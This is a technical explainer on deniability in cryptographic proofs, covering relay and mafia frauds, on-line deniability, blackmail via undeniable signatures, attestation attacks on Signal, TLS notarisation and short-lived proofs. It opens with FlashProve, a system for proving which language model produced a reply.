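In November 2026, Anthropic and academic and industry collaborators released FlashProve, an open-source prototype whose proofs anyone can check. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) presents it as a way for users to detect whether a routing service has substituted another model or an attacker has tampered with the reply.

The team tested FlashProve on Llama 4 Maverick, a model with 400 billion weights that uses about 17 billion of them for each token (a word or part of a word). According to Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, committing to the weights takes about 39 minutes and is enough for roughly 16 million requests. A single H100, an Nvidia data-centre chip, then proves about 110 tokens a second. The proof for a 1,024-token request is 18.78 megabytes, and a verifier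 needs about 17 seconds to check it on 24 processor threads, or 21 on one.

FlashProve's speed depends on handling requests together. Razzaq (2026), in *Anthropic Releases FlashProve*, reports 111 tokens a second for a batch of 24 requests, which takes nearly four minutes, but only 17 for a single request, which takes about one minute. The prompt and reply together can have at most 1,024 tokens. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you*, reports that the only earlier proof for the same model took 14.3 hours per 1,000 tokens. FlashProve takes about nine seconds for that many tokens in a full batch.

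Proving a reply with FlashProve still takes about 72 times as much GPU time as ordinary inference, and about 94 times as much as inference on a server under the heaviest load tested. A provider could save money by proving only a random sample of its replies. Proving one in a hundred would add 72 to 94% to its GPU costs. If the provider had secretly used a cheaper model for a tenth of its replies, a sample of 100 would miss all of these only about once in 38,000 times, as long as the provider could not predict which replies it would have to prove.

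Fast proofs of neural network inference no longer seem to require private checking. FlashProve proves an entire exchange with a very large language model in less time than Mystique needed for one image, although the two systems ran on different hardware. FlashProve's verifier needs neither a GPU nor the weights, whereas a VOLE verifier's work grows with the size of the computation. Any reader can check the same FlashProve proof, while a VOLE prover has to repeat the process for each verifier.

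The proof relies on hash functions, which should withstand quantum computers. The team used Lean, a language for computer-checked mathematics, to prove that the protocol is sound and zero-knowledge. Pogorelec notes that the team does not promise that the paper, the Lean protocol and the running code match exactly. The two verifiers, a slow one in Lean and a fast one in C++, gave the same result on every test proof. The prover's code has no such formal checks. A mistake there should not make a correct verifier accept a false statement, but it could leak the weights, because that code hides them.

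### What a FlashProve proof establishes

A valid proof shows that the weights behind a particular commitment produced a particular reply, but not that they are the weights the provider advertised. An independent evaluator could help by demanding proofs while testing a model and publishing the commitment, so that users can check that their replies come from the same model. The match has to be exact, so the team's proofs for a version of Maverick with 4-bit weights don't cover the ordinary inference in the cost comparison, which used 8-bit numbers.

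The proof doesn't show that the reply is true or that the model is safe. It also doesn't show that a customer asked the question, since the provider can write a prompt itself and prove the model's answer to it. A regulator could use proofs to confirm that a provider served approved models for the replies it proved, but not to learn anything about replies without proofs or what the provider's other chips were doing.

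A customer can forward a reply and its FlashProve proof to a journalist, and the provider cannot plausibly say that the customer invented the exchange. The provider could say that about a screenshot or an ordinary VOLE proof, because the customer could have forged either one. A provider that wants FlashProve's speed without giving customers such evidence could, in principle, prove that "the committed model produced this reply, or I know the customer's secret key".

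## Third parties who take part while the proof is running

Suppose a judge watches the jealous reporter's filming over a live video link. Each time the double enters the cave, the judge flips his own coin and calls out a side. The reporter can't cut the failed scenes, because the judge has already seen them, and he can't agree on a list of sides with the double in advance, because the judge picks the sides. The double has about one chance in a trillion of passing forty of these trials in a row. If Mick Ali passes them, the judge has as much reason to be convinced as the first reporter had.

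The same happens with Schnorr's protocol. A verifier without the secret can send the judge the commitment 13, prepared for the challenge 3. If the judge sends 5 instead, the correct response is 7 + 5·7 = 42, which reduces to 9, and the verifier cannot calculate it. A simulator would rewind and try again, but nobody can rewind the judge. A verifier who invents a run is therefore in the same position as a cheating prover, who almost always fails because the protocol is sound.

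Off-line deniability doesn't protect a prover whose verifier works with an outsider during the run. That requires on-line deniability. Dodis and colleagues give the example of Bob, the verifier, talking to Alice while a law-enforcement agent reads her messages and supplies his replies. Making the verifier commit to its challenges first, as Goldreich and Kahan do, doesn't help, because the agent can make the commitment and Bob can forward it.

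### Relaying a proof

The first well-known attack of this kind was a fraud against shops, which Desmedt, Goutier and Bengio called the mafia fraud in *Special Uses and Abuses of the Fiat-Shamir Passport Protocol*. Adi Shamir had said that he could use his identification protocol in a Mafia-owned store a million times without the owners learning to impersonate him.

In their story, a customer is about to pay in a Mafia-owned restaurant by proving his identity. At the same moment, the owner's accomplice picks a diamond in a jeweller's shop and claims to be that customer. The accomplice radios the jeweller's challenges to the owner, who puts them to the customer and radios the customer's answers back. Neither the customer nor the jeweller notices. The owner learns nothing that he could use later, as Shamir said, but the fraud only requires relaying the answers while the proof is running.

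The fraud requires the two transactions to happen at the same time. It also fails if the jeweller reliably checks a unique physical description of the customer. But Desmedt and colleagues point out that this check would make the zero-knowledge proof pointless, since the customer could reveal his secret openly and nobody else would match the description.

Brands and Chaum proposed distance-bounding protocols to prevent the mafia fraud. In these protocols, the jeweller times the answers to detect whether they are being relayed. Brands and Chaum left open the problem of the terrorist fraud, in which the real customer helps the accomplice. *Distance-bounding proof of knowledge protocols to avoid terrorist fraud attacks* (Bussard and Bagga, 2004) extended their scheme to prevent both frauds. These protocols protect a jeweller who doesn't want a relayed proof, but a judge who has agreed to the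 relay would ignore the delay, so the prover would have to detect the relay herself.

Liskov and Micali's *Online-Untransferable Signatures* describes how a verifier can relay a proof to a willing outsider. Berkeley makes Alice a signed job offer and proves to her that the signature is valid. Alice, hoping for a better offer, forwards the messages to Stanford during the proof, and Stanford is convinced because it is in effect the recipient of the proof. Stronger forms of zero knowledge don't seem to help if nothing distinguishes Stanford from Alice. The thesis *Enhanced Security Models for Network* makes the more general argument that if only the prover has a secret, the judge can compute all the verifier's messages, so no sound protocol is deniable toward the judge.

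### Choosing the challenge jointly

A relay convinces the person who picks the challenges, but anyone else watching has to consider that this person may have told the verifier the challenges in advance. Damgård and Pedersen report in *New Convertible Undeniable Signature Schemes* that Desmedt and Yung showed in 1991 how a single run can convince a whole group of verifiers who distrust each other.

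Desmedt and Yung attacked Chaum and van Antwerpen's undeniable signatures, in which the verifier sends s^a·yA^b and Alice replies with m^a·g^b. In their attack, the members of a group chose a and b together by a coin-flipping procedure. Chaum objected that the members could deceive one another, because anyone who knows a and b can compute a reply that passes for any message.

Eve has obtained a damaging message that Alice signed and wants to be able to convince Alice's enemies that it is genuine. Jakobsson's *Blackmailing using Undeniable Signatures* repairs the attack by ensuring that nobody knows the combined a and b until Alice has answered.

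1. Each enemy picks a secret a and b, computes s^a·yA^b, and sends Eve a commitment to the result. Eve does the same and shows everyone all the commitments.
2. The enemies reveal their results to Eve but keep their a and b secret. Eve multiplies all the results together and sends the product to Alice as her challenge.
3. Alice answers. Eve sends the enemies a commitment to the answer and the message.
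4. The enemies tell Eve their a and b, and she checks the signature.
5. If Eve decides to expose Alice, she publishes everyone's a and b, Alice's answer and the message.

In the toy group from the section on named verifiers, Alice's secret key is 7 and her signature on m = 3 is s = 2. The following table shows a run with two enemies.

| | a | b | s^a·yA^b |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eve | 1 | 4 | 13 |
| First enemy | 2 | 3 | 2 |
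| Second enemy | 3 | 1 | 12 |
| Combined | 6 | 8 | 13 |

Alice raises 13 to the power 8 and replies with 2, which is correct because 3^6·2^8 reduces to 16·3 = 48, which reduces to 2. Each enemy knows that Eve had to fix the answer before she learned his a and b, so she could not have computed it herself. The commitments in the first step stop Eve from choosing her contribution last to cancel out the others.

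Until Eve publishes the values, the enemies can't check the signature or even learn the message, even if they pool their information, so she can demand money from Alice first. Alice may not realise that she has confirmed the damaging signature, because challenges for all her signatures look equally random. Eve can get her to sign a harmless message and then use the confirmation for the damaging one. Jakobsson adds that several people can check different signatures with one answer by multiplying their challenges together.

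Damgård and Pedersen doubted that the attack was realistic, because the group generally needs multiparty computation (computing a joint result without sharing the inputs), which in 1996 was often feasible only in theory. But Jakobsson's version needs only commitments and multiplication. Schnorr's protocol is even easier to attack, since each member can commit to a random number, wait for the prover's commitment, and then reveal the number to be added to the challenge. Damgård and Pedersen also say that designated-verifier protocols prevent the attack completely, but this works only if the verifier alone holds his secret key. Otherwise, a group could generate the key jointly.

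### Bulletin boards and beacons

A public service can take the place of a verifier's accomplice. Dodis and colleagues imagine a bulletin board that gives every post a time-stamp and an unpredictable identification number. The verifier posts each message it receives from the prover and derives its next challenge from the post's number. Anyone who trusts the board can check the record afterwards, including a judge who learns of the run a year later.

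This is stronger than hashing, because a forger can't retry in private. Each attempt leaves a public post with a number that the forger can't predict. If the verifier announces the run in advance and labels each round, a second post for the same round exposes the forgery. With forty one-bit challenges, the forger then has about one chance in a trillion per announced run, which is enough for good evidence.

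A verifier who uses a randomness beacon, which publishes fresh random numbers at set times, also has to show that the commitment existed before the beacon published the challenge. Otherwise, if the beacon publishes 3 at noon, a forger can wait until then and construct the transcript (13, 3, 6). The verifier can show that the commitment 13 came first by, for example, posting it on the board before noon, because the board's operator writes the timestamps and the verifier can't.

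Dodis and colleagues suggest that somebody could also design a public service specifically to destroy a protocol's deniability. *Enhanced Security Models for Network* describes a protocol in which a dishonest verifier can gather evidence by interleaving its messages with messages from other people's runs.

Cryptographers disagree about how much this matters. Di Raimondo and colleagues, who proposed three key-exchange protocols for deniable use, acknowledged that a judge who collaborates during a run can obtain proof of it, but they considered such attacks to have minimal practical significance. The thesis argues, however, that the internet already offers services that can stand in for a live judge. Its example supports this claim for any protocol that requires rewinding and gives the verifier no secret key.

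### The informant and the misinformant

Dodis and colleagues defined on-line deniability in 2009 for message authentication, in which a sender proves to a receiver that a message came from her. The definition compares two experiments.

- **With an informant:** The sender and receiver run the protocol. An informant observes the run and talks to a judge throughout.
- **With a misinformant:** The sender and receiver do nothing. A misinformant talks to the judge and pretends that a run is taking place.

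The protocol is deniable on-line if for every efficient informant I there is an efficient misinformant M such that, for every efficient judge J,

|Pr[J answers "real" with I] − Pr[J answers "real" with M]|

is negligible.

The judge has a private, live connection to the informant or the misinformant, whichever is present, and neither can rewind him. He can look up public keys himself but can't question the sender or receiver. The informant and misinformant can each take over the sender or receiver, which gives them everything in that party's memory, including its secret key. The judge finds out when this happens.

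It is enough to consider an informant who obeys the judge and reports everything he sees. The judge can therefore tell him to take over the receiver and relay challenges, or to take them from a bulletin board. A misinformant must be able to respond to any such instructions as they arrive.

Dodis and colleagues proved that a protocol meets this definition if and only if it securely implements authentication in the framework with global setup. In the ideal process, a trusted party delivers the sender's message, and an attacker sees the message but receives no evidence of it to show anyone. A protocol that meets the definition therefore remains deniable when other protocols run alongside it. In the older framework, even ordinary digital signatures count as implementing authentication.

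### Why the receiver must know a secret key

If the receiver has a secret key, a misinformant who corrupts the receiver can play the sender's part without rewinding. In a designated-verifier proof, for example, the misinformant can use that key to answer each challenge as it arrives.

This works only if the receiver knows the key. Suppose the judge picks the secret key 3 and gives the receiver only the public key, 8, to register. The judge can then run the receiver's side himself, with the receiver relaying messages. A misinformant would have to convince the judge, who holds the receiver's key, that the sender is present, and a secure authentication protocol prevents this. This is why Dodis and colleagues need an authority that knows every party's secret key. Without one, deniable authentication is impossible even if the attacker has to choose its victims before the run. In their model, honest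 parties may also use their secret keys only in the authentication protocol, since another protocol might leak them.

### Taking over a party during or after the run

With registered keys, deniability is easy to achieve if the attacker must choose in advance which parties to take over. The sender's and receiver's public keys determine a shared secret. In the toy group, a sender with secret key 7 computes 8^7 and a receiver with secret key 3 computes 13^3, and both get 12. The sender uses the shared secret to compute a tag for her message, and only the two of them can make or check the tag. A misinformant who has taken over the receiver can make the tag himself. One who has taken over neither party can make up a shared secret, because outsiders can't distinguish it from the real one.

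The second method fails if the judge can later demand that the misinformant take over the receiver. Suppose the misinformant has been making tags with the invented secret 9. When he has to hand over the receiver's secret key, 3, the judge computes 13^3 = 12 and finds that the earlier tags are wrong, whereas in a real run they would have been right.

No protocol based on registered public keys avoids this problem if the attacker can take over parties at any time, even if the parties can erase data. Dodis and colleagues' proof also covers parties who use each secret key for only one run, and an attacker who only impersonates one party to the other. If the parties can't erase data, the result holds even for an attacker who waits until the run is over to take them over.

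The proof uses the fact that deniability requires a simulator that can play the sender live without her secret key. An impostor could run this simulator to try to fool the receiver, but the receiver could use his own secret key to detect a simulation that convinces everyone else. The proof therefore goes through a series of experiments in which the attacker takes over the parties later each time.

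In the first experiment, the attacker takes over both parties at the beginning and completes the protocol with their real keys, so the receiver accepts. Each later experiment adds more simulated messages before the takeover. In the last, the simulator plays the sender for the whole run against the real receiver. If the receiver's chance of accepting changed noticeably between experiments, a judge could use the difference to tell an informant from a misinformant. The receiver must therefore almost always accept the simulator, so an impostor can pass as the sender.

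*Enhanced Security Models for Network* shows how attacks on the sender and the receiver are linked. One attacker simulates the sender while interacting with a simulated receiver, and another simulates the receiver while interacting with a simulated sender. The same two simulators interact in both cases, so the results are identical.

The table summarises the results for message authentication. "Shared secret keys" means that each pair of parties already has a random key in common.

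| Keys | When the attacker can take over parties | On-line deniability |
|---|---|---|
| Public keys registered without knowledge of the secret keys | Before the run | Impossible |
| Registered public keys that parties know | Before the run | Possible with one message |
| Registered public keys that parties know | After the run | Impossible without erasure |
| Registered public keys that parties know | At any time | Impossible even with erasure |
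| Shared secret keys | At any time | Possible with one message |

Shared secret keys avoid the difficulty because no public key limits what they can be. A misinformant who made tags with an invented key, such as 9, can take over the receiver and claim that 9 was the key in the receiver's memory.

### Aborted runs that incriminate

Shared keys are inconvenient on a large network because every pair of parties needs one. Dodis and colleagues therefore designed a protocol that uses registered public keys to create a shared key and is deniable as long as it finishes. They call it "key exchange with incriminating abort".

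The protocol uses dual-receiver encryption, in which the sender's secret key and the receiver's secret key both decrypt the same message.

1. The sender asks to set up a key.
2. The receiver encrypts a random number and sends it.
3. The sender encrypts a reply that contains this number, a random number of her own and a temporary public key.
4. The receiver encrypts a reply that contains her number and the new shared key, which he has also encrypted with the temporary public key.

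Each party checks every message and aborts if something doesn't match. If the run succeeds, the shared key is random and unrelated to the parties' long-term keys. The parties can use it for any number of deniable messages, even if an attacker later takes over the parties.

The danger is in the third step. An attacker can pose as the receiver, send the sender a number, collect her reply and break off the run. Only someone with one of the two long-term secret keys could have produced that reply. If the attacker later obtains either key, he can use the reply to show that one of the two parties was trying to talk to the other, but not which one. The reply doesn't reveal any later conversation or help him forge messages.

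The guarantee covers attackers who take over parties before or after the exchange, but not during it. Dodis and colleagues explain that an attacker who could take over parties at any time could prevent every abort by taking over a party just before it complained. They left open whether a protocol with public keys can do better.

### Other protocols and their limits

Di Raimondo and colleagues proposed three key-exchange protocols that offer different amounts of protection. In SIGMA, both parties sign values that are supposed to be random, and these signatures are evidence that they took part. The receiver can also hide a statement of his choice in one of the values the sender signs, much as a verifier can hide text in a Schnorr challenge.

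In SKEME, each party proves its identity by decrypting a random value instead of signing. But a judge can encrypt a value himself and give the receiver only the ciphertext to send. If the receiver then reports a message authenticated with the resulting key, the judge can check the message and conclude that the sender decrypted the value, because the receiver didn't know it.

HMQV combines the parties' long-term keys with temporary ones. The thesis says that it appears to be deniable on-line if the attacker chooses its victims in advance, but Dodis and colleagues say they have not verified this. HMQV protects the sender less well if the receiver's long-term key is seized later. An attacker can cut the connection to the receiver, impersonate him and save the temporary secret it used. The attacker can't check the sender's messages, but a judge who later seizes the receiver's long-term key can.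 Even an honest run can incriminate the sender like this if the parties don't erase their temporary secrets. The thesis still suggests that HMQV may be the best practical choice, because it is far more efficient than the protocol with incriminating aborts.

Liskov and Micali designed signatures for cases like Berkeley's job offer, where the recipient must also be able to enforce the signature later. Schuldt and Matsuura credit them with noting that the usual definition of non-transferability covers only off-line attackers. In Liskov and Micali's scheme, Berkeley encrypts a value that specifies the message, proves to Alice that it did so correctly, and signs the encrypted value along with parts of the proof. If Berkeley later refuses to cooperate, a trusted confirmer can turn the result into an ordinary signature.

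Alice can simulate the proof live with her secret key, but she can't forge Berkeley's signature on the encrypted value. Berkeley must therefore be willing to issue invalid signatures to anyone who asks. Alice could use an invalid signature to simulate a convincing proof for Stanford, so Stanford learns nothing from a real proof. A signature loses this protection if the confirmer or Berkeley converts it into an ordinary signature.

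Stanford also has to believe that Berkeley would issue invalid signatures. Alice and Stanford must not have been colluding when she registered her key, or they could have arranged for Stanford to hold the secret. Liskov and Micali consider this reasonable because there is usually a time before two separate parties begin to collude. Even if they were colluding at registration, the scheme still prevents Alice from convincing Stanford after the proof is over.

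## Trusted hardware and notaries as witnesses

A live judge has to be available while the proof is running, but a tamper-proof device can take his place. Bob, the verifier, loads the device with a program that correctly follows the verifier's protocol, then passes messages between the device and the prover. Even years later, he can show the result to anyone who trusts the device, without their having to trust him.

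### The trusted agent

*On Tamper-Resistance from a Theoretical Viewpoint* (Mateus and Vaudenay, 2009) calls such a device a trusted agent. Its holder loads a program when he first switches it on, and it can never run another. Its memory is private, and it displays each output together with the program or a short digest of the program. Only the holder can send it messages, but he can show the display to anyone.

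Suppose Bob loads the verifier's side of Schnorr's protocol for the public key 13 onto a trusted device. He enters the prover's commitment, 9, and the device draws the challenge 3. Bob passes the challenge to the prover and enters her response, 4, and the device displays "accepted". Cindy can read the program, so she knows that the device received 9 before it drew 3, which the transcript alone could not show her. Bob could not have staged this without the prover, because he can't rewind the device or choose its challenges.

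Mateus and Vaudenay prove that no proof of knowledge of a hard-to-find secret is deniable if a dishonest verifier has a trusted hardware device and the honest parties use none. If such a proof were deniable, a simulator could get the device to display "accepted" without the prover's help. The device displays this only after a successful run, so the simulator would itself be a successful prover. In a proof of knowledge, anyone can compute the secret from a successful prover's program, so the secret would not be hard to find.

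Deniability can return if the honest parties have devices too, as the table shows.

| Prover's device | Honest verifier's device | Dishonest verifier's device | Deniable proofs |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | None | Possible |
| None | None | Ordinary | Impossible |
| None | Ordinary | Ordinary | Possible |
| None | Ordinary | One that can operate another device | Impossible |
| Ordinary | Any | Any | Possible |

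In the third row, the verifier must use his device to commit to his challenge before the proof starts. A simulator can see the challenge as he enters it and prepare a matching commitment. In the fourth row, Bob runs the whole verifier, including the inner device, inside an outer device, so he never sees the challenge.

In the last row, the prover enters her secret into her own device, which checks it and shows the result to the verifier. He can't show that display to anyone else, because the device belongs to her. A signed statement from the device would not be deniable, since he could forward it.

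### Keys that never forge

Bob can make a designated-verifier proof convince Cindy too by having a device generate his key pair. The device publishes the public key, keeps the secret key from Bob, and runs a program with no instructions for forging proofs. When Alice's proof arrives, Bob shows Cindy the program and the public key, and she can conclude that nobody on Bob's side forged the proof.

Registration doesn't prevent this if Bob only has to prove that he knows his secret key, because the device can give that proof for him. Separating him from his accomplices while he registers doesn't help either if he can bring the device with him.

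Mateus and Vaudenay show that the stricter remedy, in which Bob hands the secret key itself to the authority, restores non-transferability even against on-line judges. However, it requires key escrow, so the authority keeps a copy of everyone's key and can deceive Bob with forged proofs.

They also prove that the authority's ability to convince verifiers of false statements is unavoidable unless the prover uses a trusted device. Suppose Cindy plays the honest verifier and Bob relays her messages to Alice and the authority. If the protocol is non-transferable, Bob could have convinced Cindy without Alice, using only his exchange with the authority. The authority can play both sides of that exchange, so it can convince an honest verifier in the same way, even if the statement is false.

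In *Complete Knowledge*, Kelkar, Babel and colleagues call a key encumbered if its holder can use it only as a device or a committee permits. They look for a way to show that a key is unencumbered without giving the key to an authority. *Liquefaction* (Austgen, Fábrega and colleagues, 2024) presents a cryptocurrency wallet platform that breaks the common assumption that one person or organisation controls each private key.

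Kelkar and colleagues' first method uses a second trusted device, whose program gives the key to its holder on request and attests that it does so. This assumes that nobody can run one such device inside another. Their second method uses chips built for mining cryptocurrency, which compute hashes very quickly and accept only unencrypted input. Bob has to solve a puzzle within a time limit by hashing many Schnorr-type transcripts, almost certainly including two with the same commitment and different challenges. As in Schnorr's protocol, anyone who sees two such transcripts can calculate the key, so anyone who can watch the chip's input can get it.

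*SPoCK* (D'Antona, Hoffmann and Pietrzak, 2026) makes the prover compute the hashes one after another. This requires far fewer hashes, so ordinary computers may be enough for honest users.

These proofs show that whoever operates the hardware can learn the key, but that person doesn't have to be Bob. If Cindy operates the mining chip and Bob relays messages, she holds the key and he doesn't, so Alice's proof still convinces her. Cindy can't use the proof to convince anyone else, because she could have forged it.

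### Attesting to a Signal conversation

*Circumventing Cryptographic Deniability with Remote Attestation* (Gunn, Vieitez Parra and Asokan, 2019) presents a working attack on Signal, a messaging protocol designed to leave no proof of what anyone said. The attack uses Intel SGX, a processor feature that runs part of a program in an enclave, isolated even from the operating system. With SGX's remote attestation, the processor signs a statement that a particular program produced a particular output. Anyone who trusts Intel can check the signature.

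Their system has two main components:

- an enclave, based on a Signal software library, that performs all the cryptography for a conversation and records the messages;
- a modified version of signal-cli, an independent Signal program, that uses this enclave in place of its own cryptography.

Signal derives its message keys from several long-term and temporary keys. The enclave generates Bob's temporary keys and never releases them, so Bob can't calculate the keys he would need to forge Alice's messages. At the end of the conversation, the enclave attests to the whole transcript. A sceptical reader can conclude that the messages came from someone with Alice's long-term key. The reader still needs other evidence that this key belonged to Alice and that nobody had broken into her phone.

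Bob's long-term key can stay outside the enclave, so an intruder who takes over Bob's device can start collecting evidence at any time without Bob's knowledge. Alice can't detect this because the enclave follows the normal protocol.

One student with no experience of SGX built the system in less than three months. An attacker would also need an Intel-approved signing key to deploy it publicly. Gunn and colleagues don't expect this requirement to stop a well-resourced attacker, since criminals have obtained approved signing keys for other software.

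The method also works on systems without deniable cryptography. Suppose Bob's mail server checks who sends each message but doesn't sign the messages. Bob could have put a fake message from Alice in his own mailbox, so showing the mailbox doesn't prove that she sent it. But an enclave can change his password to a random one that it keeps secret, then attest only to messages that arrived after the change and that Bob did not insert himself.

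Even protocols with on-line deniability are vulnerable if Bob's long-term key never leaves the enclave, because he then can't use it to forge transcripts. To exploit this, an intruder has to take over the device before Bob creates his key, or get him to replace it, which Alice may notice.

### Countermeasures

Gunn and colleagues propose that Alice send nothing until Bob's device attests to something that protects her. For example, the device could attest that it runs the whole messaging protocol in an enclave whose program never attests to messages. This would even prevent Bob from relaying the protocol to a live judge, but Alice would have to trust that a large program contains no hidden way of producing evidence.

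Alternatively, a very small program could attest that Bob's private key is stored outside the enclave. Bob could then use the key to forge messages from Alice, so an attestation to her messages would prove little. The program is short enough to verify formally, but Bob can no longer use the enclave to protect his keys from theft.

Both defences require Alice to know about every trusted component in Bob's device. Many computers also contain a separate security chip that can attest to the state of the whole system. Someone with physical access can add another device and run the first one inside it, as in the fourth row of the table. Gunn and colleagues conclude that no protocol can both authenticate the sender and stay deniable against such an attacker.

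They therefore also suggest keeping the sender's identity out of what the device can check. Alice would use a new key for each conversation, and Bob would confirm in person that it was hers. His device could attest that all the messages came from the same key, but not whose key it was. This protects Alice only if nothing else links her to the key. A directory that matches keys to phone numbers could do so, as could a personal detail in her messages.

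Signal's developers replied that they did not consider the attack a protocol issue or a threat to deniability in practice. The developers of OTR, another deniable messaging protocol, said the attack supported their decision to adopt on-line deniability in version 4. They acknowledge in their draft specification that the attack can still succeed.

### Notarised web sessions

A person or organisation can serve as the witness instead of the device, using only software. TLS, the protocol that secures connections to websites, gives the user and the server the same secret key for authenticating data. The user can therefore forge a reply from the server, so a recording of the session doesn't prove to anyone else what the server sent.

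*DECO* (Zhang, Maram and colleagues, 2019) solves this by splitting the user's side of the key between the user (the prover) and a verifier. The toy group with p = 23 and g = 2 illustrates the split.

1. The server picks the secret 4 and sends 2^4 = 16.
2. The verifier picks the secret 2 and sends the prover 2^2 = 4.
3. The prover picks the secret 5 and computes 2^5, which reduces to 9. She sends the server 9·4 = 36, which reduces to 13.
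4. The server computes 13^4, which reduces to 18. The prover computes 16^5, which reduces to 6, and the verifier computes 16^2, which reduces to 3.

The server holds the secret 18, which is the product of 6 and 3. Neither the prover nor the verifier knows this secret alone. They then run a joint computation that gives each a share of the authentication key, k = k_P + k_V.

The prover needs the verifier's help to authenticate her request. When the reply arrives, she sends the verifier the encrypted data, which commits her to it. The verifier reveals k_V only after receiving this data. She then has the whole key and could forge a reply, but she can no longer change the data she committed to.

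The prover can then reveal part of the reply, or prove in zero knowledge that, for example, her bank balance exceeds $1,000. Zhang and colleagues warn that a true excerpt can mislead. A customer could send her bank a message containing the text "balance: $5000", open her sent messages, and reveal only those words. The proof must therefore show where in the reply the excerpt appeared. In their tests over a long-distance connection, the handshake and request took about five seconds, and the zero-knowledge proofs took 3 to 13 seconds.

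The server doesn't have to cooperate, and the connection looks like any other to it. According to TLSNotary's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the server's best chance of detecting the verifier is to analyse the timing of the messages. A website can thus lose its deniability without knowing it, as Alice did. Its other users are affected too, since the possible uses listed in TLSNotary's *Introduction* include proving that you received a private message from someone.

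### What a judge must assume about the notary

TLSNotary is an open-source project that splits the session key in a similar way. If the person who needs convincing can be online during the session, they can act as the verifier and don't have to trust anyone else's account. Otherwise, a notary acts as the verifier and signs an attestation that anyone can check later. The notary doesn't see the contents of the session, but later readers have to trust that the notary was honest.

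A judge must assume that the notary did not collude with the prover. If the notary in the example gives the prover its number, 3, early, she can calculate 18, derive the session key and write any reply she likes. The notary could also play the prover's part itself. TLSNotary's *Zero-knowledge ≠ trustless* (2026) therefore classes all current protocols of this kind as designated-verifier protocols. A zero-knowledge proof can show that an excerpt matches the recorded session, but not that the session was genuine.

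A judge can reduce this risk by requiring attestations from several independent notaries, so that a dishonest prover has to corrupt enough of them. Some projects make notaries deposit money that they lose if they misbehave. *VET Your Agent* (2025), which uses notarised sessions to record what a remote service returned to an AI agent, assumes an "honest-but-curious" notary. Such a notary may try to read the data but follows the protocol, so the assumption excludes collusion.

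TLSNotary also offers a mode that uses fewer resources, in which the notary relays the encrypted traffic and the prover later proves what it contained. In this mode, the notary must be sure it is connected to the real server and not to a machine the prover controls.

### If the hardware can be broken

Alice might reply that an attestation proves nothing because attackers can break trusted hardware. In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech and Purdue published TEE.fail, an attack on recent Intel and AMD server processors. The Hacker News (2025) reports that the researchers extracted secret attestation keys from fully updated machines. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) describes the research as an extension of an earlier attack on older processors. The attack requires physical access, but Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) points out that secure enclaves are supposed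 to withstand physical attacks.

A forger can easily get physical access to a processor by using his own machine. If he extracts its attestation key, he can sign a statement that an enclave received any message he likes from Alice. Her claim that an attestation was forged is therefore somewhat plausible if it came from a vulnerable type of processor. However, forging an attestation takes equipment and skill, whereas anyone can forge an ordinary deniable transcript with a few lines of code. A judge can reasonably ask whether the person presenting the attestation had either the equipment or the skill.

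Gunn and colleagues add that the evidence needs to convince only the people Alice wants to hide her messages from. A leak can damage her if a few local journalists trust the hardware, even if experts don't. A secret backdoor may not help her either, because if only her own government could use it, she can't plausibly claim that a foreign government used it to forge her messages.

Broken hardware also undermines the countermeasures. Bob can use a stolen attestation key to falsely assure Alice that his private key is outside the enclave, while an intact device holds the private key and collects evidence against her. Kelkar and colleagues note the same problem with their proofs, since the person who breaks one device need not be the one who locks a key in another.

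## Deniability that comes from time, memory or quantum states

Pass's impossibility result for one-message proofs assumes that anyone who can forge a proof can also use the forgery to cheat the verifier. Designers can avoid this result by giving forgers something that a cheating prover lacks, such as Bob's secret key in a designated-verifier proof. It can also be extra time or memory, which don't depend on who the verifier is. With quantum states, the receiver can instead destroy the proof and show that he did.

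### Proofs that expire

*Short-lived zero-knowledge proofs and signatures* (Arun, Bonneau and Clark) replaces the statement "x is true" with "x is true, or somebody has spent t steps of computation on this beacon value". Nobody can start the computation before the randomness beacon publishes the value. If the computation takes at least an hour and Bob receives the proof ten minutes after publication, he can conclude that x is true. A judge who first sees the proof the next day can't, because somebody could have forged it by then. Alice doesn't need to know who will read her proof or do anything later to make it expire.

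The computation must be hard to speed up by splitting it among many computers. The usual choice is to square a number repeatedly modulo a large N whose factors are secret, since each squaring needs the previous result. For example, if N = 253 and the starting number is 3, ten squarings give 9, 81, 236, 36, 31, 202, 71, 234, 108 and 26, so 3^1024 mod 253 is 26.

Checking the result is much faster. The verifier picks a random prime, say 7, and both parties divide 1,024 by it, getting a quotient of 146 and a remainder of 2. The person who did the squarings sends 3^146, which reduces to 234. The verifier then confirms that 234^7·3^2 reduces to 26. Cryptographers call a slow function with a fast check a verifiable delay function.

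The factors of N provide a shortcut, so Arun and colleagues use them as a signing key. Alice knows that 253 = 11·23, so she can reduce the exponent 1,024 modulo 10·22 = 220 and calculate 3^144, which is also 26. Even if t is in the billions, her exponent is never longer than N. To sign a message, she hashes it together with the beacon value and uses the result as the starting number. Anyone else needs t squarings to forge the signature, and the forgery is identical to the real one.

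Turning other proofs into short-lived ones takes more care. Suppose Alice combines a Schnorr-type proof with an ordinary delay function. She hasn't done the squarings, so she has to make up their result. A judge can later do them, see that her result is wrong, and conclude that she must have proved x. Arun and colleagues give several solutions:

- Alice can hide the result with a zero-knowledge version of the delay function. This adds 544 bytes to the proof and about 0.12 seconds to the proving time.
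- She can do the squarings in advance on a random number and arrange the proof so that it uses this number. She can use each precomputed result only once, because its appearance in two proofs would show that both are genuine.
- She can use a general-purpose proof system, which works for any statement and adds nothing to the proof's size, but takes an extra 60 to 70 seconds.

If each forgery requires its own slow computation, a judge may doubt that anyone performed it. Some of the constructions let a forger use one computation on a beacon value to forge proofs of any number of statements. In the general-purpose version, one computation can cover all past beacon values. The most efficient signature scheme with reusable forgeries, however, requires a separate computation for each signer.

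Dwork and Naor had already used moderately hard functions and timing assumptions in *Zaps and Their Applications* to build deniable authentication in two messages. Arun and colleagues need only one message. Their forger doesn't have to program the random oracle, but it finishes too late to deceive a verifier who checks the beacon's date.

A timestamp defeats this kind of deniability. If Bob posts a hash of the proof on a trusted public board ten minutes after the beacon publishes its value, a judge can conclude years later that nobody had time to forge it. Arun and colleagues acknowledge that their method works only if people don't routinely timestamp everything.

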